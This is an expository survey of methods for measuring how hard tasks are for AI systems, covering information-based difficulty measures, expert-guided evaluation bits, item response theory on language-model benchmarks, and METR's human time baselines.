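Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, did produce figures. They imagine a huge space of possible rules, discard those that don't fit the training data, and pick one of the rest at random. The difficulty is

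$$-\log_2 P(\text{the rule does well on new data} \mid \text{it fits the training data}).$$

If one in 1,024 of the rules that fit the training data also does well on new data, the task needs 10 bits of information beyond what the training data supply. These bits have to come from inductive bias, which is anything in a model's design that makes it favour some rules over others.

Suppose, for example, that ten switches control a light, and the solver has to learn which of the 1,024 settings turn it on. The training data include the results for 100 settings. A rule that fits these data could have the light on or off for each of the other 924, and only one such rule is right about them all, so the difficulty is 924 bits. An eleventh switch doubles the number of settings and raises the difficulty to 1,948 bits. Another 100 training examples would lower it by only 100 bits.

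Images vary continuously, so for real benchmarks Boopathy and colleagues need several assumptions. They treat each class of images as spread evenly over a sphere of its own, and assume that the learner fits the training data perfectly. They allow every rule whose output doesn't vary too rapidly as the image changes, and count all of these as equally likely. With $d$ classes and $n$ training examples, their estimate is

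$$(2d^2E - nd) \times \text{a logarithmic factor},$$

where $E$ is the number of basic wave patterns from which the rules are built up. $E$ grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Finer detail within each dimension matters much less, and so does the accuracy required.

| Benchmark | Content | Intrinsic dimension | Difficulty in bits |
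|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 14 | $10^{16}$ |
| SVHN | House numbers | 19 | $10^{31}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 27 | $3 \times 10^{32}$ |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 48 | about $10^{41}$ |

Most people would expect this order but not these amounts, since a network that does well on ImageNet can fit into 100 megabytes, which is less than $10^9$ bits. Boopathy and colleagues say they were looking for general trends rather than precise values, and their figure for ImageNet is about a hundred times higher in one part of the paper than in others.

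Other results are harder to accept. Omniglot, which tests whether a learner can recognise 20 handwritten characters after seeing one example of each, comes out at $10^{145}$ bits. Reading two MNIST digits side by side comes out at more than $10^{26}$ bits, ten billion times the figure for one digit, though a person would read one and then the other. Boopathy and colleagues explain that their imaginary learner doesn't know the two halves of the input are separate problems.

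The measure is "model-agnostic" in the sense that no trained model appears in the calculation, but the calculation also leaves out most of the task. In the switches example, the difficulty is 924 bits whatever the true rule is. "The light never comes on" scores the same as a rule with no pattern at all, though any sensible learner would guess the first rule after 100 examples. Boopathy and colleagues found the same with ImageNet. The difficulty stayed at $3.55 \times 10^{41}$ bits when they replaced the correct labels with zeros and when they used a randomly chosen rule instead.

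However, the all-zero task's difficulty fell from $3.55 \times 10^{41}$ to 0 when they chose a space of rules to suit it. The measure therefore depends on the chosen space, and it also assumes a learner that considers every rule in that space equally likely, which no person or trained network does. In a later paper, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) state this dependence openly and measure the information needed to pick out good models within a specific space. They estimate it by drawing models from that space at random and seeing how their errors are distributed.

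Neither approach is easy to apply to today's language models. Both assume a known set of training examples for the task, but a language model may have learned what it needs from any part of an enormous body of text.

### How much help an agent needs

A tester can also take one agent that fails at a task and measure how much help it needs to succeed. Suppose the agent proposes eight next steps and an expert picks the best. The choice has eight possible values, so it supplies at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and three such choices supply at most nine. In general, a choice among $N$ proposals supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits. The true amount is smaller if several of the proposals would have worked.

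These bits set a lower bound on the agent's chance of success without the expert. An agent that makes one proposal and acts on it does no worse than if it had made eight and picked one at random. Random picks would match all three of the expert's choices at least once in 512 attempts on average. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time with the expert's help must therefore succeed at least 0.16% of the time alone. Tests without the expert could easily miss a success rate that low.

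Google DeepMind used expert selection in its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where some of the tasks tested whether an agent could sustain and copy itself without human help. They included setting up an email account, installing a language model and creating a Bitcoin wallet. The procedure, as described in *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, a forum post from 2024, and in the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of the tasks, went as follows:

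1. The agent attempts the whole task several times.
2. If it never succeeds, the testers divide the task into milestones. The agent attempts each one ten times, starting as if it had completed all the earlier ones.
3. If it fails all ten attempts at a milestone, an expert steps in. At every step the agent proposes 16 actions, which the expert sees in order of the probability that the model gives them. The expert takes the first that seems to make progress.
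4. If this fails too, the testers calculate the probability that the model gives to a solution written by a person.

The milestones alone could not always show which of two models was closer to succeeding. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that on a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided attempts at each of the four milestones. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024), one of the DeepMind researchers, explains that the team wanted a fairly continuous quantity rather than a yes or no, so that they could plot it over time and predict when a model would succeed.

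DeepMind counted $\log_2 i(i+1)$ bits for choosing the proposal ranked $i$, rather than $\log_2 N$ bits. The top proposal counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the sixteenth as 8.1. The formula corresponds to a probability of $1/(i(i+1))$ that the proposal ranked $i$ is the right choice, and these probabilities sum to one over all ranks. Adding up the bits for all the steps and converting the total back into a probability gives an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding alone.

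These estimates can be badly wrong. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* reports a test on ten tasks that the models could already do at least sometimes, so the true success rates were known. In one task, the agent only had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting each result. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate from expert selection was 0.4%. A task about quantities of freon had a true rate of 58% and an estimate of 0.2%.

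The main cause is that every step adds at least one bit, even when the agent needs no help. Eight steps at one bit each bring the estimated success rate down to 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", could make it look as hard as a difficult one. The forum post concludes that no formula can convert these bits into reliable success rates. Counting $\log_2 16$ bits for every choice would make the problem worse, because each trivial step would then add four bits.

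The post suggests counting how many of the proposals at each step would make progress. The step counts as zero bits if all of them would, one bit if half would, and four bits if one in sixteen would. With ten proposals per step, this method gave 98% for the doubling task, but its 24% for the freon task was still well off. One reason may be that it treats every proposal that wouldn't make progress as a dead end, although agents sometimes recover from a bad step.

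### Hints and a fixed reference solver

A written hint can give the agent something it failed to propose, whereas an expert who only selects among its proposals can't. The length of the shortest hint that leads to success is another measure of what the solver lacks.

Several recent studies have used partial solutions in this way. *Hint Tuning* (2026) divided written-out reasoning into short episodes and gave a language model more and more of them. The model solved 36–50% of the problems without a hint. Only 25–32% stayed solved each time the model got another episode, so for most problems more help wasn't always better. A single decisive step often mattered more than the amount of reasoning supplied, so two hints of equal length may differ greatly in value.

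The best hint length also varies from problem to problem. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) used hints to train a small model and found that no fixed length worked best throughout. The best fixed length gave an average mathematics score of 31.7. Adjusting the length to each problem raised the score to 33.1 with a linear rule and 34.2 with an S-shaped curve. This is indirect evidence that equal additions to a hint don't change a solver's chances equally.

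*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures how much of its own reasoning a model needs before it can give the right answer, so the method requires no outside help. The paper states that the result depends on the model and is not a property of the problem alone.

Every measure of help depends on the agent being helped. The same task might take 20 bits of expert selection for one agent and none for its successor. Comparing agents is also difficult because one that writes a whole script in one step gives the expert fewer choices than one that types a command at a time, and experts differ in how well they recognise a promising action. For a fair comparison, testers would need to give each agent the same tools, step size and number of proposals, and replace the expert's judgement with fixed rules or fixed hints. They would then know how far each agent was from success, but to get one number for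 the task, they would also have to choose a single reference solver and keep it unchanged.

Hernández-Orallo measures this missing information with a frozen language model of 14 billion parameters. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which is explained by the hint "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The hint's size in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to each of its words, given the sequence. A word with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 adds 10. The item's difficulty is the size of the smallest hint that produces the right continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes to produce it. If the model can continue a sequence without help, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the hint adds 0 bits.

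This measure of difficulty is Levin complexity with a language model as the machine. An item's difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the performance of twelve other language models, so fewer of them generally solved the items for which the small model needed more help from hints. This is good evidence that the information one small model lacks can predict where stronger models fail, at least for sequences.

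The measure will overstate an item's difficulty if the reference model lacks a fact that other solvers know, since the hint then has to supply it. Like other estimates of Levin complexity, each score is only an upper limit. The greatest restriction is that the tester needs a hint to measure, and would therefore have to solve an open scientific problem before scoring it. Hernández-Orallo always has a hint because each sequence is generated from a known pattern.

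## Estimating difficulty from who succeeds and who fails

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for school and intelligence tests, needs only a table of results, so a tester doesn't have to find a hint that works. Each row is a solver, each column is an item, and each cell records a success or a failure. A statistical model uses the table to estimate each solver's ability and each item's difficulty. When the solvers are AI systems, the difficulties can't be solver-free, but they may be population-invariant, meaning that another set of AI systems would have given the same numbers.

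### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, multiplied a person's ability by an item's easiness to get the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a solver with an 80% chance has odds of 4. Most researchers now take logarithms, which turn the product into a difference:

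$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. Statisticians call this unit a logit.

To fit the model, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. It can adjust the abilities while keeping the difficulties fixed, then do the reverse, and repeat until the estimates barely change.

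If every solver attempts every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates, because an item's estimated difficulty then depends only on how many solvers got it right. The model also estimates how far apart the items are in difficulty, and it can compare items that different solvers attempted. Suppose half of a weak group fail one item and half of a strong group fail another. Both groups also attempted a shared set of other items, and those results put their abilities at about −1 and 1. The estimated difficulties of the two items are then also about −1 and 1, even though their failure rates are equal.

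Chess players' Elo ratings use the same formula in different units. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a logit is about 174 Elo points. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats each attempt as a game between a model and an item. When a model fails an item, the model's rating falls and the item's rises, and the model loses more points if the item's rating was low. The evaluation organisation METR uses a formula of the same form, but with the logarithm of the time a human takes in place of an estimated difficulty.

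### Comparing items whoever takes the test

Rasch wanted the comparison between two items to come out the same whichever people took part in it. Under the Rasch model it does, as these three solvers show:

| Solver | Odds on item A | Odds on item B | Ratio | Chance on A | Chance on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| Strong | 4 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Very strong | 40 | 10 | 4 | 98% | 91% |

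The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7, but the odds ratio is always 4. Item B is therefore harder than item A by the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39 logits, for every solver.

A tester can't observe a solver's odds of getting an item right, but can estimate the ratio of the odds for two items, A and B, by dividing the number of solvers who get only A right by the number who get only B right. For example, among a thousand strong solvers, about 400 get only A right and about 100 get only B right, a ratio of about 4. A thousand weak solvers give the same counts. A thousand very strong solvers give only about 89 and 22, because most of them get both right, but the ratio is still about 4. Ability cancels out of the calculation, so the tester doesn't need to know it. Solvers far above or below the items' level are less informative, so the tester needs more of them.

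The American psychometrician Ben Wright tested this in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, using the results of 976 law students on 48 reading questions. He took the 325 students with the lowest scores, none above 23, and the 303 with the highest, none below 33. From each group's results he made a chart for converting test scores into abilities, and the two charts were almost indistinguishable. Charts based on percentiles, the usual method at the time, did not overlap. The agreement is impressive, but the two groups differed only in how well they read. All were law students, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened with a different kind of reader.

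This independence holds only if the data fit the model, as the psychometric note *Specific objectivity* points out. If the solvers disagree about which item is harder, as the calculator and the child did, the program still produces a difficulty for each item, but the estimates depend on how many solvers of each type are in the table. Rasch therefore recommended checking the fit by grouping people by total score and seeing whether the items' relative difficulties stay the same across groups.

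### Discrimination, guessing and slips

Real items often break the Rasch model's assumptions. Some separate strong solvers from weak ones more sharply than others, and a weak solver can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Psychometricians have added up to three more numbers per item to allow for this:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The discrimination, $a$, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The floor, $c$, is the chance of success for a very weak solver, perhaps 0.25 on a question with four options. The ceiling, $d$, is below 1 if the best solvers sometimes make mistakes. The two-parameter model estimates only $a$ and $b$, the three-parameter model adds $c$, and the four-parameter model adds $d$.

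These models usually fit better, but they lose the simple comparison between items. For example, one item might have discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0, and another discrimination 2 and difficulty 0.5, both without guessing. A solver of ability −1 has a 38% chance on the first item and a 5% chance on the second, while a solver of ability 2 has a 73% chance on the first and a 95% chance on the second. The second item has the higher difficulty number, but it is harder only for the weaker solver and is easier for the stronger one. The difficulty number now gives only the ability at which a solver has an even chance of success.

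The Rasch model seems too simple for language models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, where a language model passes an item by responding safely or truthfully. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Allowing for guessing improved the fit on only one. So the exact cancellation that Rasch proved cannot hold on these benchmarks, although the difficulties may still be roughly stable from one set of language models to another.

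### Where the zero and the unit come from

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted chances of success unchanged, because the predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. In models with discrimination, doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, like those of the Celsius scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fixes the zero and the unit with two constraints, which can refer either to the items or to a reference group of solvers.

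The choice of zero point matters when comparing scales from different years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) sets the average ability of its 114 models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. If next year's models are all two units better and someone again sets their average to 0, every item will appear two units easier, although no item has changed. To avoid this, an analyst needs items or solvers that appear in both years. Linking and the Epoch Capabilities Index both rely on this overlap.

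### Items that everyone passes or fails

An item that no solver in the table gets right has no finite difficulty estimate. Suppose ten models of ability 0 all fail an item. If its difficulty were 3, the chance of ten failures would be about 62%. At difficulty 5 it would be 94%, and at difficulty 10, 99.95%. A higher difficulty always makes the failures more likely, so the best estimate is infinity. For an item everyone gets right, it is minus infinity.

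The difficulty is probably above about 1.05, because at any lower difficulty the chance of ten failures in a row would have been less than 5%. But the results are consistent with both a difficulty of 2, at which a slightly better model could often succeed, and a difficulty of 20.

Analysts usually drop such items. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. Analysts can instead add a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible, so that the program returns a finite number. But the prior determines how far that number lies above the lower limit, so the number doesn't measure the item's difficulty.

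Takayama and Shimizu's method partly solves this problem for multiple-choice questions by using the probability that a model gives to the correct option, not just whether the model chose it. If every model chooses wrongly, but one gives the correct option a 5% chance and another gives it 20%, the item still gets a finite difficulty. However, many companies don't reveal these probabilities, and they can't be read directly from a model that reasons at length before it answers. The method also can't be applied to tasks without a short list of options, such as repairing a large program.

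IRT alone therefore can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no current system can solve. For that, researchers need solvers who can succeed, such as people, or a way to predict difficulty from the task's content.

### Too few solvers

AI benchmarks often have thousands of items but only a few dozen models' results from which to estimate each item's difficulty, whereas school tests typically have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

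Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how unstable discrimination estimates can be. They randomly split their models into two halves, estimated each item's discrimination from each half, and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half, because many of the high estimates in the first half were due to chance. A prior that pulled extreme values towards typical ones raised the figure to 68%.

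Running the same model many times gives a more precise estimate of that model's chance of success on each item, but, as Takayama and Shimizu note, it doesn't add independent solvers. A thousand attempts by one model can't show whether the same items would be hard for another model.

### Do the difficulties hold for other solvers?

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for six datasets from public leaderboard results, using between 4,354 and 5,870 language models for each. They then sorted each dataset's items into ten difficulty levels and tested Qwen3 models, which they had left out of the estimation. These models got fewer items right at each harder level, so the order of difficulty carried over to a new model family.

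The same difficulties had little to do with human-based measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in a worked solution. The two highest correlations were 0.56, with answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49, with the number of steps in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither measure was reliable elsewhere. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. But most of these measures record how long or advanced a question is, not how many people get it wrong, so they may be poor guides to human difficulty too.

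Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, asked 18 language models more than a thousand multiple-choice questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. They compared the probability each model gave the correct answer with the share of real test-takers who got it right. On one set of intermediate reading questions, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Most other correlations were weaker, and on some fourth-grade history questions the models were more confident in the correct answer where pupils did worse. This is better evidence that people and language models differ, though one model's confidence is a noisier measure of difficulty than the success rate of thousands of models.

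When language models stand in for people in estimating difficulty, a change in the order of the items matters more than a change in their overall level. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten language models made the 1,031 items of a Brazilian national test look easier than they were for people. If every item had looked easier by the same amount, only the scale's zero point would have moved. But if the models changed the order of difficulty, among the history questions for example, the scale would not be usable for pupils.

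#### Translating the items

Another way to test a difficulty estimate is to keep the same solvers and change the wording of the tasks. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 language models, and 400 exam questions in seven languages to 103 models. They estimated the difficulties separately in each language and compared them. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

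Under the Rasch model, the average rank correlation of item difficulty between two languages was about 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for the exam questions. It was 0.72 between German and Russian, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. For discrimination, the average correlation was about 0.10. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in one language may therefore fail to do so in another, even if its difficulty is similar.

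For a model trained on little Swahili, every problem may be harder in Swahili than in English, but this alone would not change the order of the problems by difficulty. Dhar and colleagues therefore used the items with the most stable ranks to align the difficulty scales across languages, then looked for other items whose difficulty had still shifted relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the exam questions had shifted by a statistically significant amount, including 69% of the exam questions in Swahili. Across all the items they tested, the average shift would change a model's chance of success by roughly 22 percentage points.

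This shows that an estimated difficulty depends on a question's wording as well as on the underlying problem. If someone calibrates a mathematics benchmark in English and then translates it, they can't assume that the difficulty estimates still hold. Rasch's claim could still be true, because it concerns different solvers attempting the same item, and a translated question is arguably a new item.

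#### Mapping which models suit which items

The Rasch and two-parameter models both assume that a solver with more ability has a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, dropped this assumption. Their model places every solver and every item on a two-dimensional map, and subtracts the distance between them from the log odds of success:

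$$\log(\text{odds}) = \theta - b - \text{distance}.$$

A solver can then do well on the items near it and badly on those far away, regardless of its general ability. Luo and colleagues fitted the map to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly, but on 2,158 items (37%) one was right and the other wrong. If each model had independently had a 56% chance of answering each item correctly, they would have disagreed on more items, about 49%.

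The pattern of successes is much stronger evidence against the Rasch model. The task Web of Lies asks whether a person is telling the truth, given what other people say about each other. A model called BgGPT got all 122 of the items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Under the Rasch model, no choice of abilities and item difficulties could make both results likely. Whether the "Yes" or the "No" items came out as easier would depend on whether the table had more models like BgGPT or more like Hebrew-Gemma.

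These two models were probably not solving the puzzles. Across the whole collection, items with the same correct answer tended to lie close together on the map. In a separate experiment, this tendency was stronger when the researchers scored models on the letter of an option instead of its text. Some of the variation therefore comes from the test format, and a better format might remove it. But the format doesn't account for all of it. Even after Luo and colleagues allowed for each model's tendency to do better with particular answers in each task, adding the map reduced log loss, a measure of error in predicting unseen results, from 0.354 to 0.332. The improvement is only about 6%, so ability, difficulty and answer habits together account for most of what can be predicted here.

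### Finding faulty items

If an item's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly is marked as failing. The item then looks very hard, and better models are more likely to "fail" it. Researchers can use this pattern to find wrong answers in the answer key.

Land and Bikel fitted the four-parameter model to each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1, so that a very strong model would almost always succeed, and once with a ceiling of 0, so that it would almost always fail. They ranked the items by how much better the second version fitted the results. In the top 200, leaving aside questions with no single best answer, 95% of the official answers were wrong. For example, the official answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

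Another language model, GPT-5.4, decided which answers were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models, because checking some 20,000 items by hand was impractical. If all the strong models make the same mistake, this procedure would count it as correct. Land and Bikel also acknowledge that a wrong official answer can produce the same results as a good trap. If weak models guess at random and stronger ones choose a tempting wrong option, the item looks faulty although its official answer is right. The method therefore provides a list of suspicious items for people to check. The list is less accurate with fewer solvers, as 98% of its first hundred items were faulty with all 114 models but only 71% were with seven.

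Models can also have learned the official answers, which makes items look easier than they are. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspicious answers on one group of benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. The model may have seen the answers during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Either way, its results are poor evidence of how hard the items are.

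### Language models as a narrow population

Language models learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

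Some of this agreement has causes other than similar training. People also choose the same tempting wrong options, and when an official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. Even so, a hundred similar models provide less information than a hundred independent solvers, and standard uncertainty calculations will overstate the precision of the difficulty estimates.

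The more serious problem is that a narrow population can fit the Rasch model perfectly. Suppose every AI model in a table is good at summarising documents but bad at counting letters because it reads text in chunks of several letters. The letter-counting items will be rated harder. Using any half of the models will give the same result, and no check of the fit will reveal a problem, because such checks can only detect differences among the solvers in the table. Yet a simple program that reads one letter at a time could count the letters easily and would be unable to summarise the documents.

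Using a wider variety of language models helps a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs of models wrongly accepted the same false claims, as read from the models' internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. *RIDE* (2025) compared IRT difficulties of mathematics problems with human ratings. The correlation was 0.34 with 35 varied models and 0.28 with 11 models from the Qwen family, though part of this small gain may come from having more models.

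Adding people to the table brings in a different kind of solver, but it doesn't produce a single difficulty that is right for everyone. Suppose an arithmetic puzzle is one logit harder than a maze for people and one logit easier for language models, a milder version of the reversal that Wang and colleagues found. With equal numbers of people and models of similar overall ability, the two puzzles will appear equally hard. With nine models for every person, the arithmetic puzzle will appear about 0.8 logits easier. Neither estimate matches the difficulty for people or for models, and the estimate changes with the mixture.

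A better approach is to estimate the difficulties for people and models separately and compare them. This comparison checks for what psychometricians call measurement invariance, and *Position* (2025) argues against interpreting a model's score on a human test like a person's score without first checking for it. Items that have the same relative difficulty in both groups can link the two groups on a common scale, as the stable items did in Dhar and colleagues' comparison of languages. The remaining items need separate difficulty estimates for people and models.

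People can also succeed at some tasks that no AI system can do, so their results give those tasks a finite difficulty. But item response theory (IRT) requires many people for each item, and few testers can afford to have hundreds of experts attempt a task lasting several days. With only a handful of experts, recording how long each one takes gives much more information than recording whether they succeed.

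## Measuring how long a task takes a skilled person

Human time is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task. Testers can measure it before any AI system can do the task, and everyone understands minutes and hours. The best-documented measurements come from METR, which uses them to calculate an AI system's time horizon, the human time of tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

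### METR's procedure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original procedure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds some details. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes a self-contained task, with instructions and a program that scores the result automatically. If many scores are possible, the writer also sets a target that counts as success.
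2. METR recruits baseliners, people paid to attempt the task under timing. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.
3. METR drops the attempts that missed the target and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times.
4. If it has no reliable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate, or on the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

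The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one baseliner takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the human time is $\sqrt{30 \times 120} = 60$ minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75. In a geometric mean, taking half as long and taking twice as long cancel out, so one very slow person has less influence on it than on the ordinary average.

The first suite, in 2025, had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five give an idea of the range:

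| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

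METR treats the RE-Bench tasks differently because they have no natural end point. They are machine learning research problems on which a solver can nearly always improve its score by working longer. Kwa and colleagues assign each task a fixed human time of eight hours, and count an AI agent as successful if it matches the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours.

### One long task or many short ones

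METR counts a set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one problem and finish within the hour without knowing what the others had found. It treats searching for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way, since people could also divide the text among themselves.

Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand. A second programmer can't start on the fifth problem until somebody has solved the first four. The rule therefore keeps a task's size from being counted as difficulty, even though an earlier example of ten additions showed that size alone can cause failure.

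Real projects often fall between a single task and a set of independent ones. A programmer might spend ten hours building a five-page website, two hours on each page, but all five pages have to share a design and a database. METR excludes work that someone could "trivially" split into independent pieces, and whether that rule excludes this website is a matter of judgment. One tester might record a ten-hour task and another might record five two-hour tasks, even though they agree on how long each page took.

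### Whose time it is

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know their field but generally haven't seen the project before. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelance contractor, and thinks its figures probably overestimate the time an expert would need in an ordinary job.

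Timing people who are new to a codebase can greatly overestimate how long a task takes someone who knows it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to make in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A maintainer already knows which file to open, how to run the tests and why the code is written as it is, while a contractor has to find all this out before changing anything. A repair that takes the maintainer an hour could therefore have a correct human time of either one hour or two working days, depending on who is timed.

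Knowing the project makes the largest proportional difference on short tasks. Suppose a newcomer needs 30 minutes to find their way around the code. A ten-minute repair then takes 40 minutes, four times as long, but a five-hour repair takes only 10% longer. The experts' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, leave out the time needed to learn the code. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this may be part of the reason time horizons grew faster on those repairs than on METR's own tasks. If someone combined the two sets without correcting for this, the times would be roughly comparable for eight-hour repairs but very different for ten-minute ones.

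Human time also leaves out the years of training that came before the task. A radiologist may need two minutes to read a scan that someone without medical training couldn't read in a month. The two-minute figure reasonably describes the radiologist's work but poorly reflects how much a solver has to know.

### Failed attempts and chosen tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 558 attempts at the RE-Bench tasks and at HCAST, a collection of software tasks that mostly take between a minute and several hours. Only 286 of them succeeded. The human times of the longer tasks therefore come from about half of the attempts. (On the very short tasks, which take less than a minute, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, so it hardly matters there.)

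Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, after two and eight hours, and the other two give up, after six and eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is four hours, but the four people worked a total of 24 hours to produce two solutions, or 12 hours per solution. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a later comparison of different fields, did lengthen a task's estimated time when people's success rate was low.

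The case for ignoring failures is that people give up for reasons that have little to do with the task. Someone paid by the hour has no strong reason to hurry, and someone paid only for success may abandon a long job as soon as an easier one comes up. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on how often people succeed because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. But the failure of the person who stopped after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that only if the person was stuck rather than bored. METR's times are right only if almost none of the failures came from people being stuck, which seems unlikely.

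*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking failed attempts into account raised AI systems' time horizons by 28–47%, so a horizon of ten hours would become 13 to 15. The doubling time of these horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as one would expect from an error that affects all tasks about equally. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, horizons of one hour and four hours become two and eight, which are still two doublings apart.

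An error that grows with the length of the task would be worse. Baseliners have some choice of tasks, and a programmer who has worked on molecular simulations is more likely to choose a task about one. The recorded time is then shorter than it would have been for a programmer picked at random. If the strongest baseliners also tend to take the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shortened the most. If they work twice as fast as the others, a task that would take ordinary baseliners 16 hours is recorded as eight, while a one-hour task attempted by ordinary baseliners is still recorded as one hour. AI progress from the shorter task to the longer one would then look like three doublings when it was four. ErnestScribbler identifies this as the one bias that could change the doubling time and that the available data can't test, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

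### How accurate the times are

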